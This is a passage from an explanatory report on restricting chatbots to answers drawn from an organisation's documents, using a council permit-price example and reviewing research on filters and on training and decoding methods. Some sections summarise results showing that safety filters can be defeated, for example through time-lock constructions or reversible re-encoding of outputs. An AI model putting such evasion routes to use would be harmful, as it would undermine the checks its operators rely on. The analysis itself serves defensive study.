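Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, come closest to a proof. They show that transformers, the type of network behind most current chatbots, can produce any output for nearly all settings of their weights, if somebody can freely choose the numbers that go into the first layer. Users can only type text, which the software converts into a fixed set of numbers, and Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems don't directly cover such prompts. In a demonstration, they got GPT-2, a 2019 model, to output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper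 article. The sentence couldn't have been in its training data, so a model's ability to produce a text doesn't prove that it learned it in training.

The theorem also assumes that the policy is a definite set of texts, but few real policies start out that way. GDS's developers wanted to keep political rhetoric out of GOV.UK Chat's answers, but until somebody specifies what counts as rhetoric, there is no correct way for a filter to classify a borderline answer. In practice, this vagueness may cause more disputes than undecidability does.

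### When a perfect filter would take too long

For answers of limited length, a perfect filter exists in principle but could be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove two results about this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, both of which assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many machines working at once. Cryptographers have several candidates.

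The first result is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no input filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. This matters because operators usually want a filter to use much less compute than the model it protects.

The second result is that, for some models, no efficient output filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does. Judging whether these outputs are harmful takes far more computation than either the model or the filter has. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge.

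Both results show that bad cases exist, but not that they are common. In 2025, Ball and colleagues conceded that the model they construct for the proof may behave in a contrived way. In the final version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that an outside body's filter should work for any model, so one bad case defeats a general guarantee. That is fair, but they also conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, and a worst-case theorem doesn't establish this for a particular product. The theorems also concern filters outside the model, so they don't directly cover probes that read its internal activity.

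Glukhov and colleagues prove a separate theorem for texts of limited length that doesn't depend on computing time. Suppose a model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule the user gives it, and the filter doesn't know the rule. Any harmless text could then stand for a harmful one, so a filter that judges by meaning has to block everything or nothing. This is consistent with the finite table because the table assumes that each text is either forbidden or permitted, whereas in the theorem that depends on what the reader can recover from the text. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that operators who need guarantees write rules about the form of a text instead of its meaning.

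For the council's chatbot, these results matter mainly if somebody tries to misuse it. Checking whether a page gives the price of a permit as £52 doesn't need vast amounts of computing.

### Three rules for a chatbot tied to documents

Amer and colleagues don't discuss chatbots that answer from documents, so this application of their theorem is not a published result. Suppose the council's page reads "A resident's permit costs £52 per vehicle, up from £45." The council could tell the chatbot to quote the documents word for word, to say only what follows from them, or to use only the documents. Whether an answer obeys any of these rules depends on the page, so the filter has to judge the page and the answer together.

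| Answer | "Quote word for word" | "Say only what follows" |
|---|---|---|
| "A resident's permit costs £52 per vehicle" | Pass | Pass |
| "£45", as the current price | Pass | Block |
| "Permits for two vehicles cost £104" | Block | Pass, if "follows" includes arithmetic |
| "A permit for your van costs £52" | Block | Depends on whether a van counts as a vehicle |

The quotation rule is decidable because the filter can search the supplied documents for the answer and pass it only if it appears there as one continuous stretch. If the rule allows several quotations in one answer, it also needs a minimum length for each, such as a whole sentence, because otherwise the model could assemble new claims from single words in the documents. A filter can enforce this rule perfectly and still pass a quotation that is out of date or misleading out of context, like the "£45" in the table.

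Whether a filter can perfectly enforce the second rule depends on how the council defines "follows". If it writes its parking rules as yes-or-no conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not", software can check every combination. Twenty conditions give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, which a computer can check easily. If the rules and answers can use the full language of first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some", the question becomes undecidable, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936. A program can search for a proof that the answer follows and will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise it may search forever. A filter that gives up after ten seconds and blocks the answer would have no misses but some false blocks.

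Council pages are in ordinary English, and careful readers disagree about what follows from them. The council could avoid the disagreement by defining "follows" as whatever its groundedness checker accepts. The checker would then enforce the rule perfectly, but only because the rule would permit everything the checker passes, including a wrong price. Anyone judging a promise of perfect enforcement therefore needs to know the definition it relies on.

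The third rule has no column in the table because it restricts the source of an answer rather than its text. A chatbot can write the same sentence from the page or from memory, so the sentence alone doesn't determine whether the chatbot followed the rule. The theorem doesn't apply because there is no set of forbidden texts to decide. Limiting the length of answers doesn't help either. Even if every reply had to be a single price, a table of all possible replies would have no correct verdict for "£52".

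The council can perfectly enforce a similar-sounding rule about what the system looks up. Fetching a page is an action, so a monitor can refuse every request for a page outside the council's website. The council could then accurately tell residents that the chatbot searches only the council's pages, but the model would still have its training knowledge when it wrote the answer.

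## Designs that change what the model can draw on

A guardrail layer doesn't change the model's weights or calculations. An operator who wants a tighter restriction can make the model rely less on what it learned in training, use a model that learned less, or have the model choose an answer instead of writing one.

### Training a model to use its documents

Much recent work aims for models that can judge whether to rely on a supplied document or on what they learned in training, partly because forcing a model to follow its documents can make it read them less well. To train a model to always follow the document, a developer could reward it whenever it repeats the document and penalise it whenever it repeats what it learned in training.

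In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) sorted the mistakes that models made when a passage contradicted their training. Sometimes the model gave the answer from its training, and sometimes it dropped that answer but took the wrong one from the passage. They compared a plain prompt with two kinds of method that push a model to rely on its documents, using altered versions of the MuSiQue and SQuAD question sets.

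| Method | MuSiQue: kept remembered answer | MuSiQue: misread passage | SQuAD: kept remembered answer | SQuAD: misread passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Prompt that stresses the passage | 9% | 6.4% | 9% | 14.1% |
| Adjusted word scores | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9% | 16.4% |

Adjusting the word scores nearly halved the first kind of error on MuSiQue, but the combined rate of both kinds rose from 18.8% to 21.6%. Zhang and colleagues think that suppressing a model's knowledge damages its ability to compare that knowledge with the passage. This is plausible, since a model also needs what it learned in training to read the passage.

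Their own method, FaithfulRAG, prompts the model to write down what it already knows about the question, finds the parts of the documents closest to those facts, and has the model compare the two before answering. It doesn't train the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 86.3% on the altered SQuAD passages and from 95.2% to 96.6% on unaltered ones. Accuracy improved even though the method puts remembered facts, such as the £45, into the model's input. That seems risky because models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment followed a document less often after giving their own answer. The drawback is that the model must write several rounds of text before the user gets an answer.

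*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that changes the model's weights. It starts with a debate in which the model proposes an answer, a stronger model criticises it, and a third decides when to stop. The researchers then compare the answers with the known correct one and label each example by whether the model's memory, the passage or both supported it. Training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong answers from the debate less probable. The debate happens only in training, so it doesn't slow the finished chatbot.

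The table gives the share of single-step questions that two models answered correctly.

| Model and passage | No passage | Passage in the prompt | After TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct passage | 31.7% | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong passage | 32.3% | 11.3% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, correct passage | 39.9% | 76.4% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrong passage | 42.7% | 24.9% | 44.9% |

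Before TRACE training, both models did worse with a wrong passage than with no passage. Afterwards, they did slightly better with a wrong passage than with none, and made better use of correct passages. The gains were less reliable when useful passages were mixed with distracting ones, as they often are in search engine results. On one such set, Llama scored 31.2% after TRACE and 33.6% after ordinary further training.

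The training also made some answers stop too soon, such as "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States". Huang and colleagues added a penalty for stopping early. Removing the penalty lowered the average score across six tests from 65.5% to 61.4%.

TRACE would suit a chatbot that searches the open web, where many pages are wrong. It's a poor fit for a council that wants its chatbot to answer from the council's own pages, because some of the training examples reward the model for overriding the passage. The researchers labelled those examples using known correct answers, which a chatbot in use doesn't have. It could therefore override a price the council raised last week, since the new price contradicts the model's training just as a misprint would. The training examples also leave out questions that neither the passage nor the model's own knowledge could answer, so TRACE doesn't teach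 a model to decline.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, leave the original weights frozen and add a small gate to each layer. The gate controls how much the layer's feed-forward network, the main source of training knowledge, adds to the running total. Instead of the network's full output, the layer adds

g × (output of the feed-forward network), where g = 2 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and z is a weighted sum of the numbers entering the network, plus a constant. The gate g lies between 0 and 2. A value of 0.5 halves the network's contribution and 1.5 increases it by half. Every gate starts at 1, which leaves the model as it was. The model then writes several answers to each training question, and the gates' settings shift towards those that produced answers matching the reference. Li and colleagues let the gates go above 1 because the documents may be incomplete or unreliable, in which case the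 model's own knowledge could help.

On six sets of questions, SPARK raised the average score of a model with 1.7 billion weights from 56.0 to 67.0. An 8-billion-weight model in the same family gained less than a point, from 75.1 to 75.9. On a separate test built around conflicts, the larger model improved from 21.3% to 30.3% on multi-step questions but only from 27.2% to 28.6% on single-step ones. The side effects were small. SPARK lowered the smaller model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 1.2 points, while retraining all the model's weights lowered it by up to 5.1.

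A gate turns a whole network up or down, so it can't target one fact, such as an old parking price, without affecting whatever else that network contributes to the sentence.

### Changing the choice of words

Context-aware decoding leaves the weights alone and changes the scores that determine each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced it. At each step, the software runs the model twice, with the documents and without them, and combines the results:

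final score = (1 + α) × score with documents − α × score without documents

The operator sets α. When α is 0, the formula changes nothing. Higher values more heavily penalize what the model would have written without the documents. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the documents contradicted the model's training.

Suppose the council's page gives £52 for a permit and the model remembers £45. With α = 1 and these invented scores, the choice changes.

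| Answer | Score with the page | Score without it | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| £52 | 2.0 | 0 | 2 × 2.0 − 0 = 4.0 |
| £45 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0 |

If £45 and £52 are the only two candidates, the model would ordinarily answer £45 about 62% of the time. With the formula, it answers £52 about 88% of the time. Any α above 0.2 makes £52 the more likely answer.

The model could still answer £45 if its memory of that figure were stronger. If £45 scored 6.0 with the page and 6.5 without it, its final score would be 5.5, and the council would have to set α above 1.6 to get £52.

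The formula can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, because it raises the score of anything the page makes more likely, even if it doesn't answer the question. Suppose the model already knows the price is £52, which scores 6.0 with or without the page. The page also lists £61 for a second car, which scores 4.0 with the page and 0 without it. An ordinary model answers £52. With α = 1, £52 still scores 6.0 but £61 scores 8.0, so the model gives the resident the price for a second car.

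The original results were striking, but the models tested are now very old. On passages with a swapped answer, LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. FLAN-T5 11B, which already followed instructions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and it dropped from 85.5% to 82.5% on the unaltered passages.

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, repeated the test on six newer models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. The formula raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted the models' training and lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where it made 7.1% of previously correct answers wrong. Doubling α increased the average loss on ordinary passages to 7.7 points.

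The value of this trade depends on how often the documents conflict with the model's training. If q is the share of questions with a conflict, the average gain is 7.8q − 2.1(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above about 21%. A council whose prices have all just changed might reach that figure, but most organisations probably wouldn't. An operator that considers repeating old prices worse than other errors could accept a lower share of conflicts.

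Lee and colleagues also explain part of the damage. Taking away the documents changes both the passage and the instruction to use it, so they tested each separately, by substituting an unrelated passage and by telling the model to ignore the passage. Substituting the passage typically changed the probability of the model's words 22 times as much as reversing the instruction. The instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's memory.

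They therefore built a version that makes both comparisons and gives the instruction twice the weight of the passage. It gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but made 3.7% of the previously correct answers wrong. When a passage lacked the answer and the prompt asked for "unknown" in that case, the models gave that reply 50.0% of the time, up from 44.1%.

Other researchers have tried to switch the formula off when it isn't needed. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) describes how small differences in the scores can change one word and make the rest of an answer go wrong, even if the documents add nothing useful. It proposes detecting such steps and using the scores without documents. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, this method scored only about 0.2 points above ordinary generation, averaged over both kinds of passage. It is also a problem for an organisation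 that promises answers only from its documents, because at those steps the model writes from the question and its training alone.

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) criticises these methods more broadly for presuming that the documents are trustworthy. It proposes adjusting the balance between document and memory at each step. Like TRACE, this approach relies more on judgement, which is a drawback for a council that wants its own page to take precedence.

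All these methods need the model's scores for every possible next token, so they suit operators who run their own models. They also use more computation, because the original formula runs the model on two prompts for every token, and Lee and colleagues' version runs it on three.

### Pushing the model's internal activity

The internal direction that Lou and colleagues found can also be used as a remedy, since subtracting it while the model writes makes the model favour the documents. They computed the direction from simple contradictions and applied it unchanged to harder tasks. On RGB, a test with deliberately false documents, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 62% to 82% and Qwen3-8B from 72% to 79%. The gains were much smaller on CRAG, where the retrieved pages can be long, outdated or only partly relevant. Llama improved from 23.7% to 25.8% and Qwen from 27.5% to 30.0%. CRAG seems closer to a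 working search system, so an operator will probably see gains nearer to those on CRAG.

Steering the model towards documents also affected questions that needed no correction. Lou and colleagues tested it on four sets of questions that the model had answered perfectly when no passage contradicted it. Accuracy fell to between 85.5% and 91.7%, so the model lost some correct answers but kept most of them. At the strength they used, steering changes which source the model tends to rely on, but the model can still draw on the other.

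### Leaving knowledge out of the model

A model can't recall something it never learned, so developers can limit what it draws on by removing material on a subject from the training data before they train the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology that could help somebody make a weapon out of a model's training data. Their software first searched every training document for terms from a blocklist. The stricter version dropped every document with at least two of these terms, which removed between 8% and 9% of the total. In a gentler version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

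The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered data. These models did no better than guessing on questions about the removed subject when the answer options were hidden, but did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. Further training on 300 million tokens of the removed kind of material didn't raise their knowledge to the unfiltered model's level, although earlier safeguards had failed after a few hundred steps of such training.

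The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was supplied in the input. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract along with each question. This is a gap in the defence for a developer worried about weapons, but it is useful to the operator of a chatbot tied to documents, because a model that has no knowledge of parking permits can still find the price in the document. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge in a database and open it only to trusted users.

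Adding circuit breakers, a kind of training that disrupts a model's activity on chosen subjects, also stopped the models from using the abstracts. A chatbot meant to answer questions from documents on one of those subjects would no longer work.

Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). A page about a footballer's injury could lose its medical details but keep the text about football. This method removed medical knowledge with less damage to other abilities than document filtering caused for the same effect. It also worked better on larger models. For the largest model they trained, reaching a given level in medicine would take about 7,000 times as much computing as without filtering.

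Filtering training data removes a subject, but an operator usually wants to exclude a source. To keep a council's old prices out of a model, the developer would have to find them in news stories, archived pages and forum posts, and do the same for every other organisation that uses the model. Removing all outside facts would leave hardly any text for the model to learn language from. Only the developer can filter the training data, and doing so is practical for a few subjects that the developer wants to keep out of every customer's chatbot.

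### Keeping facts in a separate store

Some researchers have tried to separate facts from language during training, so that the model learns to write a sentence about a price but looks up the price itself. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, and later work calls these models limited memory language models.

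The researchers first had a small model mark specific facts in Wikipedia, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and copy them into a database of 54.6 million entries. Each entry links a subject and a relation to a value, so an entry in the council's database might link "resident's permit" and "annual price" to £52. The training text then contained a database lookup at each marked fact.

Training normally penalises a model for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. Here, the researchers left the looked-up values out of the penalty:

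loss = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens), summed over every token except the looked-up values

Training penalises the model for failing to write the lookup, but not for wrongly guessing the £52. The model therefore learns when to use a lookup, and isn't directly trained to memorise the figure.

The paper's largest model trained from scratch had 382 million weights. When it wrote short biographies, a reference source supported 31.9% of its claims, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 34.0%.

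Switching off the database shows roughly how much had stayed in the weights. The share of claims in the biographies that were supported fell to 12.8%. The score on a test of filling in a missing word, such as somebody's profession, fell from 58.1% to 38.5%, while the ordinary model scored 52.0%. Some of those words can be guessed from the rest of the sentence, so 38.5% overstates how much the weights stored, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some facts remain.

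Deleting a fact was much cleaner than with an ordinary model. In a test with invented authors, removing entries from the database left a model statistically indistinguishable from one that had never learned them.

The original design could store only simple facts about named things. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the store hold any short stretch of text, copied word for word and linked to its source document. When the model reaches a fact, it writes a special marker. The software uses the model's internal numbers at that point to search the store, inserts the best match directly into the answer, and lets the model continue. Anything fetched this way depends on the store, so if the council changed £52 to £61 there, the same lookup would insert £61.

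With its store attached, a model with only 360 million weights did about as well as GPT-4o mini on a test of short factual questions, and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This shows how well lookup can replace memory for short facts. But a model that small would probably struggle to apply a page of benefit rules to a person's circumstances.

Training knowledge can still reach the answer in two ways. The automatic marking misses some facts, which the model then learns in the usual way. The model also has to generate the marker itself, and when it doesn't, the next words come from its weights. The search can return the wrong fact too. Feldman and colleagues insert the closest match, which for a van permit might be the price of a car permit, while Zhao and colleagues' version rejects matches that aren't close enough.

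The larger obstacle for an operator is that this design has to be part of the original training, so a council can't add it to a commercial model that already stores its facts in its weights.

### Letting the model choose but not write

The strictest option works with any model because the model writes none of the text the resident sees. Suppose the council's search returns five passages. The model reads them with the question and outputs a single number, from 1 to 5 to choose a passage or 0 for none. Ordinary software then copies the chosen passage from the council's page to the resident's screen.

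The software can enforce this exactly by setting the probability of every token except the six permitted numbers to zero before the model chooses. The model then cannot write a remembered price, which a prompt instruction could only make less likely. Even if the software let the model write the quotation itself, a filter could check that it matches the page exactly.

The council can therefore promise that every word of the answer comes from its pages. A price of £45 that the model learned in training can't appear unless one of those pages contains it. When the price rises to £61, a resident who gets the same passage sees the new price as soon as the council updates the page.

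But the passage may not answer the question in a form the resident can use. Somebody who asks what two permits cost gets the price of one and has to double it, and somebody who asks whether a van counts as a vehicle gets a general sentence about vehicles. For the tax-free childcare question, quoting the £100,000 limit on adjusted net income would have prevented GOV.UK Chat's claim that there was no limit, but the parent would still have had to work out whether their income was over it. The chatbot also couldn't combine information from two pages, explain a term or soften an abrupt sentence.

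Training still affects which passage the model chooses. Suppose the search returns the current page, with £52, and an archived one, with £45, and the model scores the current page 3, the archived page 2 and "none" 1. It then picks the current page 67% of the time. If the model learned £45 in training, it may score the archived page higher. Raising that score from 2 to 4 would make it choose the archived page 71% of the time. The user would still see only the council's text, but the price would be wrong. The council could prevent that error by removing archived pages from the search, but the model could still choose badly between two current pages.

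The choices must include "None", because without it models may pick a wrong answer where they would have declined, as some did in Kwon's experiment. Training also affects this choice, because a model may reject a passage whose price looks implausible.

Approved answers work similarly, except that staff write them for the purpose. The council might prepare 200 answers to common questions and have the model pick one. Staff can check every answer before anyone sees it, include exceptions a short quotation would leave out, and write in plain language. They can also leave a gap for the price, which the software fills from the council's database, so nobody has to rewrite the answer when the price changes.

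Approved answers can't cover every question, and they have to be kept up to date. If 1,000 residents each ask a question and the approved answers cover 700 of them, the other 300 residents need another page or a phone call. If the model also picks the wrong answer for 5% of the 700, 35 residents get an answer to a question they didn't ask. For example, someone with a motorcycle might get the approved answer about cars, which is accurate but of no use to them. A groundedness checker would pass that answer because the council's pages support every word.

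An operator could combine the designs by showing prices, dates and limits only as quotations and letting the model write the explanation around them. The promise about sources would then cover only the quotations, so the operator would have to distinguish them clearly from the rest of the text on screen. The model's explanation could still contain a claim from training, for example that the permit also covers visitors.

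Replacing the chatbot's model with a smaller one that only ranks passages doesn't remove the influence of training either. An embedding model, such as the one in GOV.UK Chat's search, learned to judge which passages resemble a question by training on text. To select passages without any trained model, the council would have to offer a plain keyword search or a menu of topics.
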